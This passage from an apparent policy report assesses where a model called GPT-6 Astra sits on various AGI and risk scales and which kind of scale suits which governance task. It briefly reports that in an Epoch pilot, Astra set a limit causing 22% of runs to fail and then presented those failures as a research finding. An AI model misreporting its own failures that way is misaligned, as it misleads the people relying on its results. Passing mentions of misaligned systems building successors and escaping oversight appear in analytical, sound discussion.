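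**AGI Score.** The hardest decision for a grader would be how to score long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 of the 100 points. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss this as a workaround and give Astra zero. Brockman told Stratechery that it matters whether a system learns and adapts as people would expect, and that whether it remembers through its weights or a scratchpad is a detail. A grader who agreed with him could give Astra some of the points.

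**OpenAI's stages.** Level 4 requires AI that can aid in invention, and mathematical discovery seems close enough to count. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, so it can contribute to original mathematics while still being unreliable at office work. This combination makes OpenAI's order of Agents before Innovators doubtful. Placing Astra at Level 5 would require evidence that it can do the work of an organisation, which separate task scores can't provide.

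**Transformative AI.** Astra may reach the lowest level because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. People can't unlearn that such attacks are possible, but better defences might restore the old balance between attackers and defenders, so the change may not be irreversible. Placing Astra higher would require predicting the effects of AI as a whole. ChatGPT's billion users don't settle Astra's level, because most of them were using ChatGPT before Astra existed.

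**Autonomy.** Someone who asks Astra to summarise a document is using it as a consultant, which is Level 2 on DeepMind's autonomy scale. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with other work while it waits. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but holds off on consequential decisions. This behaviour is roughly Level 4, where AI leads with human guidance. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Dots may be closer to Level 5, depending on how often they consult their users.

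**OpenAI's risk categories.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity when it has the right tools and access. During one evaluation, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI explained before the launch that a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

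OpenAI ran these tests without production safeguards, whereas the version released in September refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working exploit. A safety team needs to know what the model could do if an attacker removed those safeguards. If DeepMind's scale is read as measuring what ordinary users would get, the released version might rate very low for writing exploits. That rating and one based on OpenAI's tests would both be correct, because they describe the model with and without safeguards.

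**EU AI Act.** OpenAI has not said how many operations Astra's training took, but a rough estimate puts it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark, who called it the company's largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible round figure for its generation, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁰ a second. They would pass the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in under 12 days. Training a frontier model usually takes much longer than that. The EU's presumption would hold even if the estimate were several times too high, assuming OpenAI offers the model there.

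Astra's placement is clearest on the scales that use a compute threshold or name a specific danger. It is most disputable on the general capability scales, even though the debate about Astra was over its capabilities.

### Criteria for judging a claim of AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, proposes a way to assess the definitions behind such claims. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

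1. Clear test: could competent people with different views agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Breadth: does the definition require ability across very different fields, fixed in advance, or the ability to handle unfamiliar conditions?
3. Autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. Comparison: does it specify the people or standard that the system has to match?
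5. Stability: will the same rule mean the same thing later, without changes after the results are in?

A separate audit, which produces no score, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

The paper then checks a simplified claim against six approaches to defining AGI. The claim is that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

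| Approach | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim upheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about labour |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only Emerging |
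| Matching a person's full mental profile, as in the AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently, as in ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Rejecting any single definition | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No verdict |

The approach that most easily produces a "yes" has the weakest ratings, largely because the claimant can choose the tasks. The paper concludes that nobody can settle the claim publicly until the claimant specifies the definition, the tasks, the comparison group and the person who certifies the result.

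Brockman's and Huang's statements leave out nearly all of this, so there is no definition to rate. The audit can still record that both have an interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips. These interests don't make the claim wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to certify it.

The ratings warrant some caution because one author chose the definitions and scored them all. The paper calls for independent raters to repeat the exercise. The ratings are also based on the assumption that a definition should settle public disputes. A safety team that wants an early warning might accept a looser definition and more false alarms.

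Astra also weakens part of the paper's evidence against the claim. The paper cites the best competition entry of 2025, which scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2, although the conditions were not the same. The "high" rating for a clear test fits the benchmark better than the definition, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of puzzles covers every skill. If that approach had a clear test, Astra's score should have brought its supporters close to accepting the claim.

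## Whether capability levels predict effects on society

A model's capability level helps somewhat in predicting its effect on society, since a model that can't write code won't replace programmers. But the prediction isn't reliable, because several things have to happen between a good test result and a change in a country's statistics, and most of them don't depend on the model alone. If capability levels were reliable predictors, a government could use a model's level to work out how many jobs were at risk, and it would hardly matter which kind of scale people used.

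### Six steps from capability to social change

| Step | What has to happen | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model does the task under test conditions | Tests cover only work that is easy to grade |
| Reliability on real work | It copes with vague instructions and missing context | People have to check and repair everything |
| Cost | The saving exceeds the price of the software, the checking and the mistakes | The model is expensive or the labour it replaces is cheap |
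| Adoption | Organisations buy it and their staff use it | Laws, liability, mistrust or the lack of a suitable product |
| Reorganisation of work | Managers change jobs and procedures to suit it | One stage speeds up and the next can't keep pace |
| Measurable social change | The effects are large enough to show in output, jobs or health | Other changes hide them or offset them |

A small calculation shows why the second and third steps matter so much. Suppose an insurance clerk takes *h* minutes to write a letter and *c* minutes to check one drafted by AI. A share *p* of the drafts are usable, and the clerk rewrites the others from scratch. The average time saved per letter is

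h − c − (1 − p)h = ph − c

If an insurer's staff take 30 minutes to write a letter and 15 to check an AI draft, and they rewrite unusable drafts from scratch, the tool adds three minutes per letter when 40% of its drafts are usable. It saves nine minutes at 80% and about 14 at 97%. If the drafts become good enough that the insurer stops checking them, the saving rises to 30 minutes, minus whatever is lost to mistakes that get through. The last few percentage points of reliability can therefore matter more than the previous 50, and a capability score doesn't show how reliable the tool must be before checking stops.

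The insurer also has to pay for the model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models. Speed also matters. In OpenAI's simulations of computer work, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement could make the model worth using for some jobs even if it were no more accurate than its predecessor.

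### The argument from diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that the later steps matter most. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb's use soon changed world politics. They argue that no capability threshold stands out in the same way for AGI, so they expect that people won't know when a developer has crossed it, and that crossing it will have no immediate effect on the world.

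Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Before a capability raises output, companies have to turn it into products for particular trades, train their workers and change how they operate, while lawmakers and the public decide what to allow. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% and was remarkable for how long it lasted. They also expect the slowest sector to hold back the rest. For example, if AI designed new drugs in an afternoon but trials still took years, patients would wait nearly as long as before.

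Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about danger by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the system, but people decide how much power to give it when they connect it to bank accounts or laboratories. They think businesses will have strong reasons to supervise AI, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons where necessary.

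A definition of AGI based on benchmarks can be tested but reveals little about impact. A definition based on impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.

Some of their evidence is out of date for the models of late 2026. They wrote about OpenAI's o3 and observed that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel. The diffusion argument doesn't depend on models having such weaknesses, though. Even if a model never made a mistake, a hospital would still have to rewrite its procedures to use it. The argument is weaker on timing. Sarma and colleagues doubt the comparison with electricity, and software does reach users much faster than new factory wiring did. But a billion people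 using a chatbot have completed only the adoption step, and many of their employers have yet to reorganise anything.

### Automating AI research

An AI company that automates its own research can avoid some of the usual delays in adopting AI, because it already has the model, needs no outside customer, and can reorganize its work without waiting for other industries. If AI then builds better AI, the company's systems could improve very quickly while most of the economy still used older ones.

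In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast on 10 November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

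Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. It also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the existing acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

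They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the help AI gives for each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
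| Extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several use the same recent evidence from Anthropic, and the public version of METR's report, the biggest single influence, omits most of its key evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Its members aren't sure why their model was wrong. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

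The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and that it might have some sudden effects. They want early-warning systems for it, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a company could have AGI without runaway self-improvement, or the reverse. On either view, then, a threshold for automated research, like the one in Anthropic's safety policy, is a better warning sign than a general capability level.

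The two sides still disagree about how far research can accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect three things to limit it: computing costs, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They also think innovation outside AI would continue at human speed. That reply works well for economic growth, which depends on millions of organisations, but less well for the effects that worry Lifland and colleagues most. Those are a misaligned system helping to build its successors and China stealing the method for training a superhuman researcher, either of which could happen without any paying customers.

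### How fast capability is growing

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks. It measures how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, a model can complete in half of its attempts. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

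A model with a 20-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for 20 hours of ordinary work. It fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks have clearer goals than most jobs do. Newsroom America describes two tests with less clearly defined goals in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train.

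The size of a step on this scale is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

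Even forecasters who expect rapid change have trouble predicting effects from time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear which horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. The two other measures they found were AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Both are closer to impact than a test score is.

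### From benchmarks to real work

The gap between capability and real work also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, compared with a calculated horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

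Naam may overstate the gap. His figure of 26.7 hours is converted from a capability index, not measured directly. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate for reasons that have little to do with AI. Naam responds to this objection and others. Even a gap one-fifth as large would matter to someone planning to give an AI a week of work.

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but "a 65% score is still a failed task". In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit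 so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, although the two models in the title top Epoch's capability index. A model can therefore lead in measured capability and still fall short of what one employer expects of its staff. Epoch is only one small research organisation, and its tasks are unusually demanding, so the scores may not carry over to a bank or a school.

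Models that score below 100% can still have an effect. Employees can use a flawed draft if fixing it takes less time than starting again. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, a small example of work passing from people to AI once the AI is reliable enough.

Designers of wider tests have to choose which work to include. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from many occupations, and Kan and colleagues criticise it for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and law. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering. An investor tracking the most advanced models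 may learn more from GDPx, but a labour ministry needs results for the fields it omits, because many people work in them.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects. Its early results, cited in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, are too old to describe current AI, but they show that a model's capability score can be much higher than the share of projects it can automate. GPT-5, which had an AGI Score of 57%, successfully automated 1.7% of 240 projects, and the best agent automated 2.5%. Clients need finished work, so partial ability may not be enough to automate a project. Nearly half the failures were work below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or unusable files.

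Definitions of AGI can deliberately leave a gap between capability and effects on society. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this excludes most jobs, which also involve many other tasks.

### Hours saved, jobs and productivity

Surveys can show whether people think AI helps them, but hours saved are not the same as output. If scientists say that AI saves them five hours of a 40-hour week, their output has not necessarily risen by the same proportion.

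That is an eighth of their time, but science may not have sped up by an eighth. The scientists may misjudge how long their tasks would have taken without help, and we can't tell from their answers what they did with the time. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a month won't run more because it has twice as many ideas, though it may choose better ones. In that case the reorganisation step would have stalled, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they don't think the production of new findings is the bottleneck in science.

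Employment figures avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they don't show what caused a change. If the number of call-centre workers fell while chatbots spread, AI might have replaced them, but companies could also have cut the jobs because customers moved to apps and websites, or because of earlier overhiring. To isolate AI's effect, economists would need to compare similar firms that adopted chatbots at different times and check whether employment fell sooner at the early adopters.

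Job counts can also leave out part of the harm. If call-centre workers who lost their jobs all found new ones at lower pay, total employment would stay the same, but those workers would be poorer.

Productivity statistics come closest to measuring an economy-wide effect, because they divide output by hours worked. They are also slow to reveal one. Suppose AI saves a fifth of all workers one hour in a 40-hour week, and every saved hour produces as much as any other. Output rises by

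0.2 × 1/40 = 0.5%

If that happens over three years, it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which a recession or a revision to the data could easily hide. A sudden rise in productivity would also be hard to attribute to AI, since productivity can increase when companies dismiss their least productive staff or when demand recovers. The statistics are better at ruling out a very large effect than at detecting a modest one. An economy growing at 3% has not reached Cotra's threshold of 30%, but AI may still have changed several of its industries.

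The recent past fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, and no economy has grown nearly that fast. This is much weaker evidence about 2027, because any speedup from using AI to do AI research would show up inside a few companies before it appeared in surveys or national accounts.

### When cheap models have large effects

Capability levels can also understate a system's effects, because a modest system can do great harm if enough people use it. This could happen in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the leading closed models at cybersecurity tasks. But its developer can't withdraw the copies people already have, and an attacker can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

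Weaker tools could still do more damage than stronger ones if they are used far more often. An agent that breaks into one target in a thousand will succeed about 1,000 times if criminals aim it at a million poorly protected systems. A far better agent that succeeds half the time will break into only about 50 systems if its developer limits access to 100 vetted testers who use it once each, and the testers will report what they find.

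## Which kind of scale suits which governance task

A model's capability level is an unreliable guide to its effects on society, so a government can't use one scale for every rule. A duty that applies before anyone has used a model needs a different kind of scale from a rule about who pays for an accident. Legal scholars' general tests for whether a definition will work in law help narrow the choice.

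### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws six requirements from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A legal definition should be:

- not overinclusive, so that it leaves out cases that don't need regulating
- not underinclusive, so that it covers the cases that do
- precise enough to show clearly whether a particular case is covered
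- understandable, at least in principle, to people who aren't experts
- practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have
- flexible enough to cope with technical progress

Maas's review for LawAI adds that developers should be able to tell whether a rule will cover a model before they release it, and ideally before they build it.

Existing definitions of AI do badly on these tests. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analysed 100 of them and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed used wording that would count a sundial as AI. Schuett would drop the term "AI" and define a law's scope by the causes of specific risks, such as a system's uses or capabilities. A scope based only on capabilities can still be too broad. For example, a law covering systems that can move physical objects would apply to vending machines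 as well as industrial robots.

Schuett also doubts that anyone can define the generality of AGI precisely enough for a law. He suggests using narrower capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is still very broad, because it arguably covers a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

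Schuett did not rate the kinds of scale in the table below, so its entries are an interpretation.

| Kind of scale | What it does best | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| General capability levels | Flexible, because they don't depend on one technique | Precision, because the result depends on the tasks and the pass mark |
| Realised impact | Not overinclusive, because the effect has already happened | Clarity in advance |
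| Responsibility-based levels | Understandable, because they describe who does what | Underinclusive, because an obedient system can still help an attacker |
| Risk thresholds | Not overinclusive, because each concerns a specific harm | Practicability, because tests are slow and often unclear |
| Training compute, a proxy | Clear in advance | Flexibility, because a fixed number goes out of date |

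### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the example of a speed limit to show that an imperfect proxy can still be worth having. A limit of 55 miles an hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it, but the police can enforce a number much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

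A fixed compute threshold for AI becomes outdated as computers get faster, as happened when the US restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The initial threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade, according to LawAI. The rule became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries, and it may have hurt American manufacturers. If speeds double every two years, the best computers become 32 times faster in ten years, so a fixed limit soon covers ordinary machines.

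The 1967 Outer Space Treaty failed because of its wording. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system to send missiles into an orbital path and bring them down before they completed a circuit. The missiles were therefore never "in orbit" in the treaty's sense, although they could strike from space and avoid American early-warning radar. In 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly covered them.

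A definition can also fail because legislators wrongly predict which technology will matter. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was obsolete in less than six years. It required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. An early MP3 player, the Rio, copied music only from hard drives, so a court ruled that the act didn't apply to it.

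*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating each rule's purpose in its text. A stated purpose may not be enough, though. The court in the Rio case acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but still followed the plain wording.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma limits what reviewing a rule later can achieve. Legislators who act early know little about a technology's effects, but by the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is difficult. Ten clinics can switch off a faulty diagnostic model in a day, but if most of a country's hospitals have reorganised their work around it, withdrawing it suddenly might harm more patients than the fault does.

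Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the difficulty starts before release, because a developer that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

Given this dilemma, capability-based scales and risk thresholds suit the early stages, because testers can apply them before there are effects to measure. Impact-based scales become more useful as evidence accumulates. The choice of scale for each of the five tasks below is this report's interpretation, based on these criteria and cases. Other people's proposals are credited by name.

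### Duties before release

A risk threshold is the best basis for duties before release, because it identifies the danger that safeguards have to address. Testing every model would be expensive, so regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models need tests, and use the results to set the safeguards the developer must provide. This approach misses small models with an unexpected dangerous skill, and harms that depend on how many people use a model.

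U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". If a duty depended only on that definition, a company could use a dangerous model for its own research indefinitely without triggering the duty. Legislators could prevent this by making internal use a trigger as well.

Companies can also evade compute thresholds if the rules leave out some of the computation behind a model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses its output to train a small one with 10²⁴. If the law counts only the last step, the small model is far below a threshold of 10²⁶. Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to the small model, including the large model's training, for a total of 2.01 × 10²⁶. His method is harder to evade, but regulators would have to trace which earlier models contributed to each new one,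 possibly through several companies.

Developers can game capability tests too, by submitting a model without its best tools and adding them after approval. A change of tools should therefore require a new approval, as Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy certificates.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once people are using a model, regulators can measure its realised impact, such as the number of users, serious incidents and changes in employment. These measures can reveal harms that develop slowly, which tests before release would miss. But they can't prevent the first harm, and it is often hard to tell how much of a social change AI caused.

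The definition of an incident determines which harms regulators hear about. According to Congress Docket's summary of S. 2938, an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. It therefore covers slow harms, which the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk exclude. However, there is no obvious date when erosion becomes significant, so a company could argue for years that it hasn't yet.

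The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Sen. Blackburn lists "AI-Related Job Effects" and "Frontier AI Model" as separate defined terms. This would let officials track lost jobs without first deciding how advanced the AI responsible was. That is sensible because a cheap system with modest capabilities can also replace people.

The easiest way for a company to game monitoring is to avoid looking for incidents. Suppose two companies sell equally faulty products and receive the same complaints. One investigates them all and reports 40 incidents, while the other investigates a tenth and reports four. A regulator who ranked the companies by reported incidents would penalise the more careful one. Requiring both to investigate a random sample of complaints, and auditing the results, would make the figures more comparable.

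### Liability

Responsibility-based scales are the natural choice for liability because courts need to know who controlled a system and who could have prevented the harm. These scales don't indicate how much care was reasonable. That depends partly on capability, because letting a weak model act alone carries a different risk from letting a strong one do so.

Aguirre would combine the two. Developers and operators of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so a victim wouldn't have to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so any responsible party could be made to pay the full damages, and the parties would settle their shares among themselves. A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little compute, or came with strong guarantees of safety.

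These exemptions would encourage companies to build safer systems, but also to describe existing systems as safer than they are. A developer might sell an agent as "passive" because a person has to click "approve", knowing that customers will automate the click. Aguirre anticipates this by requiring a passive system to stay limited "even under modest modification", though courts would still have to decide what counts as modest.

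Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong main tool for preventing large-scale disasters. He adds personal liability for executives in serious cases, court orders to halt dangerous work and, eventually, full regulation.

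### Public communication and forecasting

Most people want to know how AI will change their lives, which an impact-based scale describes better than a benchmark does. Forecasters need questions with checkable answers, and capability measures provide more of these. A public body could therefore publish both, for example one forecast of when AI will pass a specified test and another of job losses. A single headline level would hide the difference between capability and impact.

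General terms such as AGI have a place in public debate. LawAI argues that they help the public hold companies to account for their stated goals, even if those goals turn out to be unachievable. The same review warns that such terms can make a technology seem inevitable, or so speculative that politicians delay action. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre also objects to "human-level", because people differ so much and AI's abilities are so uneven.

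In public statements, a company can choose whichever definition suits it at the time, so reporters and officials should ask which definition and test it is using. Politicians can also change what terms mean. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". Courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so if the new name caught on, a law that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

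### Prohibition

A prohibition needs the clearest definition because it stops work entirely and may carry criminal penalties. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the work. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

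The statement is a public appeal, not a draft law, and its supporters have used "superintelligence" in more than one sense. Later proposals use additional tests.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's press release | Can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Capability |
| The statement's introduction | Can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Capability, with a higher standard |
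| Sanders and Casar's US bill | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Capability, or a risk threshold |
| ControlAI's UK amendment | Can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Autonomy and potential impact |

The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), and the introduction, quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, define superintelligence differently. A system that beat everyone at 60 of 100 cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the introduction's.

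The word "match" makes the definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* much wider. A system as good as an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks would qualify, so the ban would cover many kinds of AGI and arguably some models already on sale. That vagueness is a serious defect in a law with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

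ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* does not compare AI with people, but a court applying it would have to predict whether a system could "upend international stability". The campaign group also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills of this kind very rarely become law. Cappelletti says the American bill also has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

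Under all four definitions, testers can confirm that a system is superintelligent only after somebody has built it, which is what the ban is supposed to prevent. An enforceable ban therefore needs a proxy that officials can check before a system is built.

### Aguirre's five levels

Aguirre uses a proxy for the outright ban and a capability matrix for everything below it.

| Level | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
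|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
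| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

"Strong intelligence" means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. Aguirre combines the properties because each is easier to manage without the others. An expert-level system that only answers questions leaves decisions to people, and an autonomous system that only drives cars can't run a company.

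Counting strengths treats them as interchangeable, which produces odd results. Aguirre gives MuZero, a game-playing program, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so it would be at RT-2 and need audits before release. By his examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality and would be at RT-1. He concedes that an expert virology system should probably be at a higher level even if it is narrow and passive. The matrix therefore needs separate risk thresholds for particular dangers.

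The compute cap is easier to enforce because few companies make advanced AI chips and the chips could report how much computation they perform. Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ operations in March 2025, when no known training run had used that much. A 100,000-chip cluster like the one assumed in the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra would reach that cap in about 116 days.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit a thousand times lower. They set it this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The limit would therefore also cover systems that aren't dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as many operations as the limit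 allows.

Better algorithms would close the gap between these two limits. Aguirre cites an image recognition study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about seven and a half years. He would lower the cap as methods improve, while Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that improves them. Restricting research protects the proxy, but it requires officials to judge which ideas are dangerous. A developer could also present restricted work as an efficiency study for a permitted product.

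### Objections to a ban

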